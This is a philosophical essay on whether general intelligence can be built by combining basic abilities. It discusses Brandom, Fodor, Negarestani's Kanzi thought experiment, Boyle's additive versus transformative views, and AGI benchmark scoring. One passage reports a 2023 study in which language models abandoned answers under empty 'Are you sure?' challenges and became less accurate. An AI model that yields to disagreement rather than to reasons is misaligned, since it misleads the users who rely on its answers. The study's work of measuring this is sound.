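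The weak step is the assumption that each action needs its own organ. A machine that looked up the sum of any two ten-digit numbers in a table would need 10^20 entries (counting numbers that begin with zeros). A machine that adds column by column needs only 200, for the 100 pairs of digits with and without a carried 1. We can therefore infer little about how many parts a machine needs from the number of situations it can handle. This reply removes a reason for thinking that language is beyond machines, but it doesn't explain what using language involves.

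### What the parrot lacks

Descartes also remarked that magpies and parrots can utter words without thinking what they say. Robert Brandom similarly describes a parrot trained to say "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but iron also rusts reliably in damp air, and nobody thinks iron has the concept of damp. As with Negarestani's example of judging that something is blue, the parrot has the concept of red only if it grasps what follows from calling something red and what this rules out.

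Brandom takes this idea from Wilfrid Sellars, who wrote in 1956 that to call something knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Together, their views give the main argument for a qualitative gap:

1. General intelligence includes making claims and changing one's mind for reasons.
2. To make a claim, an agent must treat it as supporting some claims, ruling out others and sometimes needing support itself.
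3. Basic abilities are reliable ways of responding to the world.
4. No combination of reliable responses amounts to treating something as a reason.
5. So no set of basic abilities, however large, is enough for general intelligence.

The first premise follows from Negarestani's definition of general intelligence, and the second is a reasonable account of what claiming is. The argument depends most on the fourth. A single reliable response is not a claim, but a system of such responses may still be able to make claims, just as a house can keep out the rain even though a single brick can't.

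Some real parrots can do more than the one in Brandom's example. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot called Alex to say which feature two objects shared. When she showed him two things of the same colour but different shapes and materials and asked "What's same?", he could answer "color". In a study she published in 1987, he was right about three-quarters of the time, and he did at least as well with objects he had never seen. Alex apparently connected particular colours with the general category, which is one of the links Brandom requires. But there is no good evidence that Alex could defend an answer or give it up because of an objection.

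A better argument for the fourth premise starts from the possibility of making mistakes. Suppose a parrot says "red" when it sees red things and when it sees orange things at dusk. Its behaviour fits equally well with its being wrong at dusk and with its call meaning "red, or orange at dusk", in which case it has never made a mistake. More training would change what the parrot does but wouldn't supply a standard for what it ought to do. Brandom finds that standard in a community whose members treat some uses of a word as correct and others as incorrect.

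The philosopher Ruth Millikan instead bases standards of correctness on natural selection. A frog that snaps at a pellet makes a mistake, because snapping helped its ancestors survive by catching insects. This standard doesn't depend on anyone's language, so it could help a hard parochialist explain how a system of basic abilities can be wrong. It doesn't yet explain how such a system could respond to reasons. The frog can stop snapping at pellets, but it can't consider an explanation of why it was wrong and decide whether it agrees.

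Moynihan stresses that Negarestani's distinction between norms and facts is "formal", meaning that it lies within language and not between two kinds of thing in the world. "You ought to withdraw that claim" has a different function from "the corridor is blocked", so no list of facts would mean the same as the first sentence. Negarestani accepts that science should explain the physical conditions of thinking, but he calls it a "category mistake" to suppose that this would also explain what thoughts are as moves that follow rules.

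But a difference between two ways of talking doesn't limit what people can build. "Checkmate" depends on the rules of chess, so no description of carved wood on a board means the same thing, yet players produce checkmates by moving carved wood. The fourth premise may be true if it means only that what an agent ought to think doesn't follow from facts about its responses. The conclusion requires the stronger claim that no arrangement of such responses could take part in giving reasons.

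### Ignoring fridgeons

Brandom argues for something like this stronger claim in *Between Saying and Doing*. He rejects the view that creatures without language already have all the abilities an algorithm would need to produce language use. Schaefer's *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism* (2011) sets out the argument in order to refute it.

The objection begins with inferences that new information can overturn. Someone who strikes a dry, well-made match can infer that it will light. If she learns that the match is in a strong electromagnetic field, she should give up the inference. She should restore it if she then learns that the match is inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks such fields, and give it up again if she learns that the room has no oxygen. Almost any belief could matter to almost any inference in this way. A robot with only thirty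 relevant facts would have 2^30, or about a billion, possible sets of them to consider for each inference.

Language makes the problem worse, because speakers can define new properties without limit. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge was on, so turning on his fridge changed a property of every particle in the universe. Nobody responds to such a change by checking whether the floor will still hold their weight. Brandom infers that speakers must be able to ignore countless properties that they could attend to. He adds that "one cannot ignore what one cannot attend to", and that only speakers can pick out properties this complicated, so only speakers can ignore them. An algorithm might still produce language use, but it would have to start from an ability that already requires language.

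Schaefer replies that animals solve a similar problem. A hungry lioness usually does well to pounce on a young mammal, but not on a young elephant whose parents are nearby. A pet dog can learn that it may not lie on the bed, that nobody will punish it while its owner is out, and that the slam of a particular car door means the owner is back. While the lioness stalks a zebra, she doesn't consider spinning round three times, or whether a pebble by her paw is smaller than the zebra. She could attend to such things if a circus trainer made her food depend on them. Schaefer thinks people ignore fridgeons in much the same way until they have to discuss them in a philosophy class.

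Brandom could answer that the lioness's options, though very numerous, don't include everything a speaker can define. No trainer could get her to respond to whether a pebble is smaller than the first zebra born in the last century. This answer would preserve his claim that speakers have a wider range of things to ignore.

It would not save Brandom's conclusion. Only people who have learned some arithmetic can do long division, but it still breaks down into steps that are not division. Similarly, even if only speakers can ignore fridgeons, they might do it by combining abilities that other animals have. Brandom needs to show that ignoring can't be broken down. Schaefer finds little support for this beyond a footnote suggesting that we have no idea how to break it down, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that nobody could.

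"Ignore" can also mean either knowing about something and setting it aside, as a judge does with a piece of evidence, or never thinking of it at all, as most people do with fridgeons. A mechanism that brings a few likely considerations to mind doesn't have to pick out and reject all the others. It will sometimes miss something important, as people do.

### Fodor's modules and Carruthers's short cuts

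Fodor used the problem of relevance against a different view, that the mind consists entirely of modules. A module is a mechanism that does a particular job using only its own store of information. Vision seems to be partly modular. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after we measure them.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor argued that deciding what to believe can't work like this, because evidence can come from anywhere. For example, tree rings in Japanese cedars show a sudden rise in radioactive carbon in 774 and 775, which scientists now usually attribute to an enormous burst of particles from the sun. An astronomy module with no access to facts about trees could not have used this evidence. Fodor also pointed out that we prefer beliefs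 that make our whole view of the world simpler, and no module can judge this using only its own information.

The delivery robot could have the same problem in an office. Its email program receives a message about a fire drill at noon, and its navigation program has a map and a record of past crowds. Neither program has the information that the message matters to the route, and adding a third specialized program doesn't help unless something connects the message to the route.

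Peter Carruthers, who argues in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006) that the mind is made largely of modules, replies that Fodor confuses two kinds of isolation. A mechanism might be permanently unable to use certain information, or it might be able to use any information but only a little at a time, because it stops searching early. Carruthers argues that only the second kind is needed to keep thinking manageable.

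The robot can use a simple rule to choose between two routes with little information. It checks the most reliable cue first, such as whether a corridor was crowded yesterday, and stops as soon as a cue favours one route. If it has twenty cues and each has an even chance of favouring one route, it will check about two on average. It can use any of the cues, but it usually ignores most of them.

Carruthers argues that language also lets people combine information from separate modules. They can put the information into one sentence and repeat it to themselves, which makes the combination available to other modules. He drew on the reorientation experiments with coloured walls, but later versions of those experiments suggest that language helps with such combinations but is not essential.

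Fodor's supporters can ask what decides which cue to check first. If another mechanism has to judge which cues are relevant, the same problem arises for that mechanism. Carruthers answers that mechanisms can compete for attention without an overseer to compare them all. A mechanism that has been useful in similar situations will tend to win. This doesn't guarantee that the robot will connect the fire drill with the corridor, but people miss connections too. Scientists had been studying tree rings for decades before anyone found the carbon from 774. Fodor seems right that short cuts can't match an ideal reasoner who overlooks nothing. But his argument counts against general intelligence from modules only if people are much closer to that ideal than they appear to be.

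Fodor's objection also works only against the version of hard parochialism that seals the specialized parts off from one another, because he was not attacking minds in which any part can draw on any other.

### Learning to ignore

Brandom contrasts elaboration by an algorithm with elaboration by training. In training, the learner tries something, the teacher responds, and the learner tries again until she does well enough. Whether this works depends on what the learner happens to be like as well as on the abilities she starts with. For example, the examples and corrections that teach a child to talk would not teach a kitten to talk.

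Every child starts without language, so Brandom can hardly deny that training produces speakers. He is arguing against programmers who want to write down all the steps, and machine learning seems to avoid that objection. A program can learn to ignore something without instructions about what is irrelevant.

Suppose the delivery robot has to decide whether a corridor is blocked. It records an obstruction on its camera as 1 and a clear view as −1, and a blue carpet as 1 and a grey one as −1. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. A total of 1 means blocked and −1 means clear. Both weights start at 0.5. When the robot sees an obstruction on a blue carpet, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is correct. On a grey carpet, the same obstruction gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is too low by 1.

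A common learning rule changes each weight by a fixed fraction of the error, here one half, multiplied by that weight's input. The weight for obstructions rises from 0.5 to 1, and the weight for carpets falls from 0.5 to 0, so carpets no longer make a difference. The robot has no word for carpets or for relevance, but it now ignores a property it can detect. The designer chose the two inputs, so this falls far short of ignoring fridgeons, but it shows that one kind of ignoring needs no language.

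Brandom's position is harder to defend for large neural networks. A finished language model consists of stored numbers and a procedure for multiplying and adding them. If the model uses language, an algorithm produces language use from operations that need no language. Brandom could keep his conclusion only by denying that the model really uses language. What the model can do after training therefore matters more to his argument than the fact that it learned by training.

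This helps the hard parochialist less than it may seem. Multiplication and addition are abilities only in the thin sense that a NAND gate's switching is one. The organization is in the billions of numbers that came from training, rather than from copying a bee's perception and an ant's navigation.

### Kanzi's education

In the thought experiment about Kanzi, Negarestani gives his own account of an education. According to Moynihan, he borrows Alan Turing's idea of raising an AI like a child. He takes the acronym CHILD ("Concept-Having Intelligence of Low Degree") from the philosopher Jay Rosenberg to describe a mind that has only just begun to think.

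At first, the automaton has only senses, memory and a few goals, such as preserving itself. Negarestani draws on Kant's threefold synthesis for this stage. Kant thought that to experience an object, we must take in impressions one after another, hold on to the earlier ones, and recognize them all under a concept. The automaton has no concepts, so it can do at most the first two.

Kanzi then acquires devices for making sounds and is joined by two automata that can already speak. Negarestani calls them Sue and Matata, the names of the researcher who taught the real bonobo and the ape who raised him. As Le describes it, Sue and Matata make a certain sound when the grey item from the scene in *2001* moves behind the black pattern. Kanzi matches this sound to its own awareness of having registered the movement. It now shares with the others a label for something in its experience.

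Their reports don't always agree with what Kanzi registers. If Kanzi loses sight of the grey item, Matata might report from the other side that it is still there. To make sense of both, Kanzi needs to think of a single world that looks different from different places. It also begins to consider several possible causes for what it perceives, and what it would have perceived if things had been otherwise.

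Each label is still only a sign for one kind of situation. Le gives the example of an alarm call that signals a predator but not what kind or where. Vervet monkeys do have different calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, but a separate call for every message soon becomes impractical. Negarestani imagines that the automata gradually divide their continuous noises into a small stock of distinct sounds. These sounds mean nothing alone, but the automata can combine them into symbols, and the symbols into larger messages. Ten symbols for animals and ten for places give a hundred messages, and adding symbols for "was" and "is" gives two hundred.

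Some animals combine calls too. Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues reported in 2016 that Japanese tits scan for danger when they hear one call and approach when they hear another. When they hear the first followed by the second, they do both, but they respond much less if the order is reversed. These combinations are very limited compared with Kanzi's, but a creature without language can still combine signals.

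In the last stage, Kanzi makes claims. Suppose it says that something is red, Sue objects that the thing is red mixed with blue, and Kanzi accepts the objection. It must then call the thing purple and give up any conclusions that depended on its being simply red. Kanzi has also learned that others may challenge its claims and that it can challenge theirs.

Negarestani chose these stages by asking what judgement requires, but an engineer who followed them would still build a mind up from simpler parts, as the hard parochialist proposes. If every stage adds only basic abilities, Negarestani agrees with the hard parochialist that those abilities would be enough, but disagrees about how to identify them and how to explain the result.

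The last stage is the best candidate for something that isn't basic. Brandom describes giving reasons as a kind of scorekeeping, in which speakers track what each has claimed and is entitled to claim. A programmer could give the delivery robot a simple version of this by combining a table of incompatible claims, a procedure for yielding to reliable colleagues, and a record of who said what.

This takes only memory, matching and changes of state. The programmer can't easily write down which claims conflict across every subject, which is the problem of relevance again. A critic may add that the robot doesn't hold itself to anything, since it loses nothing by being wrong. But people who worked with an unreliable robot could stop trusting it and give its parcels to another, and it could learn to avoid this. If the critic still says that the robot only behaves as if it were answerable, she needs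 to explain what more human speakers do, and a functionalist has to explain that difference by what the speakers do.

Sue and Matata give Kanzi another point of view, a standard of correctness and a language. Kanzi might have got another point of view without them. Carla Krachun and colleagues (2009) offered chimpanzees a choice between two grapes behind lenses that made the larger grape look smaller. Some still chose the larger grape. They could apparently distinguish how something looks from how it is without anyone contradicting them in words.

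The standard and the language are harder to do without. Kanzi learned from people who already had language, so his success would not explain how the first speakers began. The same is true of any machine that learns from people who already reason. The Nicaraguan schoolchildren who created a sign language had no one to teach it to them, but they did have human brains.

The real Kanzi is evidence that spending years among people who make claims and argue about them is not enough either. In 1993, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported that he had responded correctly to 72 per cent of 660 spoken requests, many of them odd, while a two-year-old girl managed 66 per cent. Moynihan also recalls that Kanzi asked for a stick and a marshmallow near a fire and made himself a dessert. But nearly all of his own messages were requests, and he rarely made claims or argued about them. He must have lacked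 something that children bring with them. We can't tell from these results whether it was a special component or more of the memory, attention and sociability that bonobos already have.

### Language models among the speakers

Language models have learned from far more human arguments than any child has. They can now say what follows from a claim, find contradictions, ask for evidence and withdraw a statement when someone points out a mistake. If the content of a claim lies in its connections to other claims, as Sellars and Brandom hold, there is a strong case that a system that reliably does these things has concepts.

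Such a system is almost the reverse of Brandom's parrot, which responds to red things but can't make inferences about them. A model trained only on text can make those inferences, though it has never responded to anything red. Brandom thinks concepts of observable things also need links to perception, but not every speaker has to have those links. A person blind from birth can argue about colours by relying on what others see. Many models can also now process images.

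In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi (2025) argues that the models perform a functional kind of Kantian synthesis, and so create their own internal representational reality. For Kant, a person's impressions belong together partly because she can think of them all as hers. Fazi holds that the unity in a language model is that of a structure, not a self. If she is right, a machine could combine representations into an organized whole without anyone making the resulting judgements. This would support the hard parochialist on integration, but leave open whether the model can answer for what it produces.

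Krämer (2025) distinguishes language as people interpret it from the statistics of tokens, the words and fragments of words that the machine processes. On her account, the relations between tokens contain knowledge that a society has built up and is mostly unaware of, and a machine can exploit this knowledge without grasping meaning. She is surely right that the individual calculations don't involve meaning, but neither does the firing of a neuron, so she needs a further argument to show that the whole system doesn't grasp meaning.

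*Artificial Intelligence and the Ground of Reason*, a forum discussion, reports an objection by Carchidi that goes back to Descartes. Carchidi argues that human speech is neither determined, as a reflex is, nor random, so it expresses a freedom that no pattern recognition can have. If freedom means that speech has no sufficient cause, we have no good evidence that human speech is free. If it means that we can say what we have reason to say, then whether models can do this is still in dispute.

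The most serious objection to the models concerns commitment. A speaker who makes a claim can be held to it later, but a model may assert something in one conversation and deny it in another, with no record connecting the two. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal heard a case brought by a passenger who had been misinformed about refunds by Air Canada's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. The passenger and the tribunal treated the chatbot's statement as a claim, but they held the airline responsible for it.

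Models have also given up claims too easily. In *Are You Sure?*, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2023) asked ten models questions with a fixed set of answers, then challenged their answers without offering evidence. The models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time on average, and became less accurate overall. Those models are now old, and developers have worked to reduce this tendency, but the experiment suggests a good test of whether a model responds to reasons. A model that withdraws a claim as readily after "Are you sure?" as after a sound objection is responding to disagreement, not to reasons. It is much harder to deny that reasons make a difference to a model if it gives way to sound objections and stands firm against empty ones across many unfamiliar subjects.

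People don't always pass this test either, and they often misreport why they changed their minds. But they usually have a reputation to lose and colleagues who remember what they said. Engineers could give a model a lasting memory and a record of its commitments, so this difference may not be permanent.

Before language models became common, Negarestani said that no single specialized algorithm could capture our conceptual behaviour. In his conversation with Mackay in *Reengineering Philosophy*, he compares the mind to many gates that each need a different key, and predicts that there "never will be a master key". Language models pose a problem for this prediction because they acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict the next token. He could reply that this task is not specialized. A network may have to develop very different mechanisms to predict a proof, a recipe and a quarrel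 equally well, and developers then train it further in other ways.

His chapter "Galatea Reloaded" (2023), in the collection *Choreomata*, turns from language to imagination. For Kant, imagination connects the senses with concepts, as when someone sees the front of a house and takes it to have a back. An image generator can produce a convincing picture of the back, but doing so resembles making a judgement about the house only if the system could treat something as a reason to think the picture is wrong.

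Negarestani argues in his 2025 polemic against Land that reasoning requires revision to meet resistance. If so, we have to look at how people use a model, as well as at its output, to judge whether it reasons. A model that writes a program and revises it when the tests fail meets resistance even if no person objects, and much more than a model that only has to please its user.

If some models do take part in giving reasons, the fourth premise of the argument is false in its strong form, because a system made of simple operations has learned to treat something as a reason. The hard parochialist would still not have shown that basic abilities are enough by themselves, because the models learned from an enormous record of people making claims, objecting to them and taking them back, much as Kanzi learned from Sue and Matata.

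## Whether abilities stay the same when they are combined

Before Kanzi learns to make claims, it can track where the grey item is. Afterwards, it can also report what it perceives, hear Sue object, and change its mind. We could say that this learning adds a new ability to Kanzi's perception, or that it turns the perception into something else. The choice matters to anyone who tries to build general intelligence by combining basic abilities. An engineer who copies an ant's navigation into a robot assumes that this will still be the ability she needs once the robot can discuss the route. Clune's manual path to AI, in which researchers find the building blocks first and combine them later, relies on much the same assumption.

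### Two views of a reasoning animal

In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2016), the philosopher Matthew Boyle calls the first description additive. An additive theory explains perceiving and desiring without mentioning reasons. It then adds a separate capacity to "monitor" and "regulate" the beliefs that come from perception and the actions that come from desire. Boyle prefers a transformative theory, in which the ability to reason changes what perceiving and desiring are.

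Memory is a good example of the difference. In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment in which scrub jays hid worms and peanuts. Four hours later, the jays mostly looked for the worms, which they preferred. Five days later, the birds that had learned that worms go bad looked for the peanuts instead. They apparently kept track of what they had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago. A courier who has left a sandwich in one office and biscuits in another can do the same, but she can also wonder whether she remembers correctly and give her memory as a reason for looking in a particular office.

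On the additive view, the courier has the same kind of memory as the jay, and she can also assess what she remembers. On the transformative view, her remembering something is already a way of taking it to be true, and someone can ask her reasons for doing so. The jay's kind of memory is therefore not a component of hers.

On this view, animals can still have memory and perception. In *Mind and World* (1994), the philosopher John McDowell says that we share animals' perceptual sensitivity to their surroundings but have it "in a special form". Similarly, birds and aeroplanes both fly, but an aeroplane's flight isn't a bird's flight with something added.

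### Boyle's two problems

Descartes thought the mind and body were distinct things. His critics asked how the two could affect each other and what made them one person. Boyle thinks additive theories face similar problems, which he calls the interaction problem and the unity problem.

The interaction problem is whether perception and reason can affect each other in the right way. Parts of a machine can easily affect one another. The delivery robot's camera program, for example, can send "obstruction" to a monitoring program, which accepts or rejects the report. But suppose a courier believes the corridor is blocked because she sees a filing cabinet across it. If what she sees only causes the belief, as a blow to the head might, it doesn't give her a reason for it. If it does give her a reason, it seems to present something she could already accept or reject, and so seems to depend on reasoning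 after all. Desire raises the same problem. If wanting coffee only pushed the courier towards the coffee machine, her reason could allow or block the push, but she would not be acting because coffee seemed worth having.

Defenders of the additive view can reply that something may support a belief without having the form of a judgement. A map can support or contradict the claim that the station is north of the library, even though it isn't made of sentences. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that perception can entitle someone to a belief even if she can't explain why. A small child who sees a cup has good grounds for believing it is there, although she has no idea how reliable her eyes are. This reply seems right about the child's grounds. The additive theorist still has to explain how the courier comes to treat what she sees as a reason. The ability that the theory adds is meant to explain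 this, and Boyle's problem doesn't show that no such ability could.

The unity problem is to explain why a person who reflects on her perceptions and desires may call the creature that has them "I" instead of "it". A technician who monitors the robot's battery says, "It needs charging." If reason is a separate capacity that monitors an animal's hunger, why does the courier say "I need lunch" instead of "It needs lunch"? Living in the same body isn't obviously enough, since a tapeworm lives in its host's body without sharing the host's mind.

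A functionalist could begin to answer with a story that the philosopher John Perry told in 1979. He followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realized that the bag was his. He had known that someone was making a mess, but he checked his own trolley only when he thought "I am making a mess." Perhaps a monitoring program has something like the thought "I" if a low-battery reading changes its own plans, and those plans move the wheels that carry the battery.

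Monitoring explains how people know they are hungry better than it explains how they know what they believe. If someone asks the courier whether she believes that the corridor is blocked, she looks down the corridor rather than examining her own mind. She is deciding what to believe, whereas a monitor would find out what another system had concluded. Additive theorists can accept this, because they count that sort of belief as part of the reasoning that people add to what animals have. They need only perception and hunger to be the same in people and animals, and people do discover that they are hungry.

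### What people share with bees

Burge's main argument for shared perception, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), is based on the science of vision. A parcel 30 centimetres wide fills about 8.6 degrees of the visual field from two metres away, and about 4.3 degrees from four metres. A visual system that combines the angle with an estimate of the distance can represent the parcel as the same size both times. Psychologists call this size constancy, and have found it in newborn babies. Honeybees have a similar constancy for colour, and can pick out a learned colour even when the light changes. Scientists explain these abilities without mentioning reasons or language. Burge concludes that humans and many other animals perceive in the same basic sense.

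McDowell has replied that this science explains how visual systems work, not what seeing something entitles a person to claim. He may be right, but then he and Burge are partly sorting abilities by different standards. In his conversation with Mackay, Negarestani mentions that engineers mean different things by the hardness of a metal beam at different scales, from the whole beam down to its crystals, and he recommends the same care with "mind". That care is also needed with "the same ability", because a bee and a courier may both correct for the light, but only the courier can explain that the lamp makes the parcel look yellow.

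Even a narrowly described ability, such as depth perception, can vary between species for reasons that have nothing to do with language. An engineer who wants to copy depth perception from nature therefore has to choose which species to copy. In 2018, Vivek Nityananda and colleagues fitted praying mantises with 3D glasses and found that they judged distance by comparing where the image was changing in each eye. The mantises could do this even when the patterns shown to the two eyes did not match, but people could not.

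There is also evidence that a new skill can change an old one within a species. In 2011, Régine Kolinsky and colleagues reported that adults who had never learned to read were worse than readers at telling shapes from their mirror images, even when the shapes were not letters. Adults who had learned to read late in life did better than those who had never learned. The likely explanation is that readers have to distinguish *b* from *d*, whereas a cup is the same whichever way its handle points. But later work found that readers have more trouble than non-readers treating mirror images as the same when a task requires it.

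In other cases, language seems to add to an older ability more than change it. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. In 2007, Jonathan Winawer and colleagues found that Russian speakers distinguished two blues faster when the blues had different names. The advantage disappeared when the speakers had to rehearse a string of digits, so it apparently depended on using words at that moment and not on a lasting change in colour vision. We therefore have to examine each older ability separately to find out whether language changes it.

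These experiments are directly relevant to what an engineer can copy. They don't settle Boyle's dispute, because he could say that human perception is transformed even if nobody's performance changed.

### The picture on the Lego box

Negarestani's version of the transformative view begins with standards of judgement, which he thinks the "mere accumulation" of learning algorithms cannot produce. Suppose the delivery robot has two programs that learn the width of a corridor, and their results differ. A third program's estimate doesn't show which to trust. A program that tracks the errors of the other two might, but only if something already determines what counts as an error and how much it matters.

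But the error-tracking program is also a learning algorithm. Once the robot uses it to correct the other programs, the robot has more than an accumulation of programs, so a hard parochialist who expects to connect her programs can agree with Negarestani's remark. He adds that the processes must be "qualitatively integrated", but doesn't say in the conversation what makes integration qualitative. His remark counts against assembly from below only if integration also changes the processes themselves.

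Negarestani's lecture on the toy model comes closer to that claim. He compares Kant's threefold synthesis to building a Lego robot. The blocks stand for images of an object, and the picture of the finished robot stands for the concept that unites them. A red block might belong to an arm or to a roof, and only the picture makes it part of an arm. The picture also depends on the blocks, since there would be no robot to picture unless they could fit together.

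The blocks are images, not abilities, but just before introducing them, Negarestani says that Kant also identifies the mind's capacities "from above". One could therefore extend the analogy to abilities and say that holding on to earlier impressions counts as part of perceiving a robot only because of the recognition it serves.

This claim is about how we identify the parts, and it doesn't follow that nobody can make them separately. We identify a piston by what it does in an engine, but a factory can make only pistons because someone has specified the size, the material and the pressure they must withstand. Mackay describes *Intelligence and Spirit* as a set of specifications for modules that researchers could later replace, which is rather like the piston case. An engineer who worked this way would have to begin with the whole, but could still assemble it from parts.

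Negarestani thinks that higher abilities change how lower ones work. He mentions using concepts to manipulate imagination, as someone does when she pictures the back of a parcel she has seen only from the front. He also tells Mackay that emotions may have been useful shortcuts in evolution, but that people can work out what beliefs an emotion contains, ask whether those beliefs are justified, and modify the emotion or even devise new ones. A courier who learns that a growling dog is only playing may stop being afraid of it. Her fear responds to reasons, at least sometimes, whereas a mouse's presumably does not.

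The lecture also allows for addition. It quotes Kant's remark that consciousness must be "added to pure imagination in order to make its function intellectual", so the addition changes the function of what was already there. Negarestani also holds that the structures of meaning partly evolved from structures found in an automaton's dealings with its surroundings before it has any concepts, and that we can work step by step from the earlier structures to the later ones. So he can hardly object to starting with simple abilities.

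### Building a whole that changes its parts

Reason might transform perception only by giving it a new status, just as Socrates' death made his wife Xanthippe a widow even if nothing happened to her at that moment. If so, an engineer can ignore the transformation. She can install the ant's method of navigation unchanged, and its output will become evidence once the rest of the machine can treat it as evidence. The transformative view is a problem for her plan only if the parts must also work differently, as vision apparently does in people who have learned to read.

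Machine learning already produces parts that turn out differently when trained together than when designed separately. Suppose a robot should brake with a force equal to twice its speed. Its sensor multiplies the true speed by *a*, and its controller multiplies the sensor's reading by *b*, so *a* × *b* must equal 2. Two engineers working separately might choose *a* = 1, which makes the reading accurate, and *b* = 2. If the robot instead starts with both numbers at 1 and adjusts them together in small steps to reduce the braking error, both rise equally to about 1.41. At a speed of 1, the sensor now reads 1.41, which is inaccurate but produces the correct force with this controller. Connecting this sensor to the separately designed controller would produce a force of 2.83 instead of 2.

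In 2014, Jason Yosinski and colleagues found something similar in an eight-layer image-recognition network. They froze the early layers, reset the later ones to random values, and retrained those on the same images. When they split the network near the middle, it did not fully regain its accuracy, apparently because layers on either side had adapted to one another. Training all the layers together had produced that accuracy originally, and the network regained it when they let the early layers change too.

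Even if combining abilities transforms them, building a mind might still be possible. McDowell himself says that human beings are "born mere animals" and that their upbringing transforms them into thinkers. Boyle associates the transformative view with Aristotle and the additive view with Descartes, though *Human Rationality* (2021) questions whether this use of the two philosophers is justified. Aristotle compared the higher kinds of soul to a quadrilateral, which contains a triangle only potentially, since the triangle isn't there until someone draws a diagonal. But anyone can make a square by joining two triangles of the right shape, even though the finished square contains them only potentially.

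If abilities do have to work differently in a reasoning creature, engineers cannot perfect perception, memory and desire separately, connect them, and expect general intelligence without changing them again. This counts against the hard parochialist's premise that researchers can abstract the right abilities from below, because the abilities in the finished mind would differ from the ones they copied. It also makes the premise about quantity doubtful, because the finished mind would not just have more of the same abilities.

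Engineers could still train the parts together, or raise a machine in stages that reshape its earlier abilities, as Kanzi's education may have done. They could also design the whole first and then build the parts separately, if they could work out in advance how each part must behave in the whole. A hard parochialist who used either of the first two methods could still say that basic abilities were enough to begin with, provided the training did not bring in a missing ability from people who already had it. But she would have to retest her robot's navigation each time it learned something new, because she could no longer infer from a good result on navigation alone how well the robot could find its way while explaining where it was going.

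## What tests of AI systems show about combining abilities

Most tests of AI systems measure one ability at a time, such as a delivery robot's navigation. To draw conclusions about general intelligence, researchers have to combine the results, and the simplest way is to add them up.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and each of these into narrower ones. The paper uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score, and a score of 100 per cent would mean AGI.

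| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
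| Storing long-term memories | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out a rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; tell whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

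The paper scores only these two models, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2025, so the totals show where AI stood a year ago. GPT-5 scored zero out of ten for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers cover up this gap with "capability contortions", in which one ability stands in for another. For example, a model can reread the whole record of a project each time it needs a detail. They think this takes a lot of computation and expect it to fail on tasks that last for days or weeks.

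A courier with a bad memory, however, may do her job well with a notebook. A functionalist should object to a workaround only if it works worse than the ability it replaces. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that rereading does work worse, but their claim is about its performance, which better engineering could improve.

Their definition is less demanding than Negarestani's. It deliberately leaves out physical skills, and the list includes nothing like negotiating or revising one's own values. The list also mixes basic abilities, such as noticing an odd object in a picture, with abilities that depend on language. A machine could therefore score 100 per cent without giving us reason to think basic abilities were enough.

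### Whether strengths can make up for gaps

Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that adding up the scores also lets strengths hide gaps. Suppose one system scores 50 per cent on all ten abilities, while another scores 100 per cent on five and zero on the rest. Both average 50 per cent, although the second system cannot do half the things on the list.

The geometric mean tells them apart. To calculate it, we multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root. The first system still gets 50 per cent, but the second gets 0, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Both kinds of average belong to a family of generalized means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ,

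M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, in which low scores count for even more.

| Scores on ten abilities | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
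| Five at 90%, five at 10% | 50% | 30% | 18% |
| Five at 100%, five at 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this average, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the objection. They warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent but no long-term memory would be badly impaired, and recommend publishing the ten scores as well as the total. On Fourati's average, the system without long-term memory would score less than 40 per cent.

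Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5. One of the model's ten scores is zero, which would normally make the geometric mean zero, but the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny number. The result depends largely on the arbitrary choice of that number. The scores in the table above give about 39 per cent if the zero is replaced with one hundredth of full marks, about 15 per cent with one millionth, and about 8 per cent with one billionth. The combined measure is less sensitive to this choice.

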